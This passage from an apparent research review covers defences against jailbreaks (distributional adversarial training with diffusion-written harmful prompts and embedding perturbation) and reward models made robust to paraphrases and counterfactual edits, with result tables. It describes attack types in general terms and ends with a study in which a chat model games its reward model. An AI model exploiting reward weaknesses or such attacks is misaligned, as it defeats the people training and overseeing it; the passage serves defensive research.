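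The proposed remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds prompts from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes a response to a given prompt. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also suggest prompts that would fit a given response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that were most effective against the model they wanted to protect. They then perturbed the embeddings of these prompts during training:

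$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x|y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)}\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

Here *y* is a harmful response, *r* is a refusal and *x′* is a harmless prompt. The first term makes refusal more likely than the harmful response, even under the worst perturbation the search finds. The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model, θ₀. The method combines embedding perturbation with new examples written by a model.

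The researchers also prove that the true risk and the risk on generated prompts differ by at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the diffusion model's prompts are from the real distribution. The theorem supports the idea, but nobody can measure ε for natural language, so it can't be used to predict how well the method will work.

They tested the models with five kinds of attack on 100 behaviours from a different collection. The table gives percentages. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours for which at least one of the five attacks succeeds. The next two columns show the results for attacks written by a diffusion model and for the most successful of the other four. "Harmless requests" is the share of requests the model answers on XSTest, a test for needless refusals. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both attacked text and perturbed embeddings.

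| Model and training | Any attack | Diffusion-written attack | Best of other four | Harmless requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 100 | 98 | 99 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Embedding perturbation only | 88 | 88 | 13 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| MixAT | 77 | 77 | 4 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| DAT | 36 | 32 | 8 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 99 | 98 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
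| Embedding perturbation only | 93 | 92 | 14 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| MixAT | 75 | 75 | 5 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| DAT | 18 | 14 | 5 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

On Llama, perturbed embeddings and diffusion prompts protected against different attacks, so only the combination lowered the worst case. However, it also reduced the share of harmless requests that the models answered, by 20 percentage points for Llama and 28 for Qwen. General knowledge was less affected, although Qwen lost 3.5 to 4.6 points on two sets of science questions.

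Two further experiments support the argument about coverage. In the first, increasing the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour used in training from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion-written attacks on Llama from 54% to 22%. The second showed that the quality of the prompts also mattered. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time after training on the 16 most effective prompts and 61% of the time after training on the 16 least effective, which was worse than the 54% after training on a single effective prompt.

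DAT beats MixAT only on the diffusion-written attacks, which use the same kind of generator as DAT's training prompts. The two methods did about equally well against the other four attacks. DAT's advantage is therefore close to inoculation, as with paraphrases from SCPN. The comparison also leaves out requests in the past tense or in other languages, the failures that motivated DAT. Embedding perturbation on its own provides better evidence of transfer. It changes no words, yet on Llama it lowered the success rate of the best of the other four attacks from 99% to 13%.

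### Reward models that score paraphrases alike

Developers also improve chat models by training them to write answers that get higher scores from a reward model. Augmentation is simpler for a reward model than for a chat model because a reward model's output is a number. A reward model's weaknesses also matter more, because the chat model can learn to exploit them during training.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark, after changing the text in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some models that had scored over 95% on mathematics fell to as low as 73% when the two answers swapped formats for the final result.

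They then trained a reward model *R* with a consistency loss. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* with human score *s* and a paraphrase *ỹ*, the loss is

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with α = 10. Plain augmentation instead trains the model to give the paraphrase the human score too. Suppose the human score is 4 and the model gives the answer 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5. The loss is 2.5 with plain augmentation and 10.25 with the consistency term, nearly all of it from the disagreement between the two versions.

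The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the better answer, before and after the changes to the text.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary training | Plain augmentation | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
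| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues stress that the consistency loss roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to changed text on difficult chat prompts, from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety prompts, accuracy fell on both versions, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original. On the other three prompt types, accuracy on changed text rose by three to four points.

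Although the model trained only on paraphrased answers, it also coped better with typos, irrelevant text and altered code. On difficult chat prompts, its drop on paraphrases only fell from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while its average drop on the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty seems to act as a general regulariser, as embedding perturbation and random noise do, rather than teaching the model about paraphrases in particular.

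Wu and colleagues also had a chat model write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the consistency-trained reward model's choices to the ordinary one's in up to 59% of cases.

Two later studies applied similar training to models that process images as well as text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently improved the consistency and accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B as a reward model. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a robot-control model's success rate fell 38 points when its instructions were paraphrased. Further training on the original instructions left a gap of 32 points. The same amount of training with paraphrases closed the gap, and the model handled new paraphrases equally well. Adding a consistency loss had no measurable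 benefit.

### Reward models trained on counterfactual answers

A reward model must also detect when an answer gets worse. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adapts counterfactual augmentation for this purpose in a method called Crome. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model is then trained to score the better version higher.

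Rewriting can also change irrelevant features. If the more accurate version is longer, the model may learn to reward length. Crome therefore also shows pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the logistic function, the tie loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

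It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A model that scores the longer answer higher regardless of the question therefore incurs a penalty.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method that adds comparisons unrelated to the question. On the original RewardBench, a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. With a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, Crome raised the average by 1.1 points over RRM but lowered accuracy on difficult chat prompts from 64.8% to 61.7%.

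On the Crome paper's reconstruction of reWordBench, Crome improved the Gemma model's accuracy by up to 9.1 points and did better on 21 of 23 changes, none of which it had trained on. A repeat of the experiment used a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, to write the edits. Accuracy on the changed text was then 60.0% with ordinary training, 64.7% with RRM and 67.9% with Crome. Much of this gain comes from the reward model being better overall. In the main experiment, Crome lost 19.8% of its original accuracy when the text was changed and RRM lost 21.5%, so Crome was only slightly less sensitive to the changes.

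Training on counterfactual answers alone worked less well than combining them with any kind of pair labelled a tie. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase a tie, but note that paraphrasing can accidentally change the answer's quality. The best results on changed text came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the rewrite and the better answer a tie. As with SALAD's positive and negative copies, training worked better when it included both changes that should affect the model's output and changes that should not.

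A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test can still be exploited by a chat model that trains against it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model on data that targeted the weaknesses a chat model had exploited. When they trained a chat model against the new version, the chat model's rewards kept rising while an independent measure of quality first improved and then fell, as before. Most of the weaknesses it exploited this time were new.
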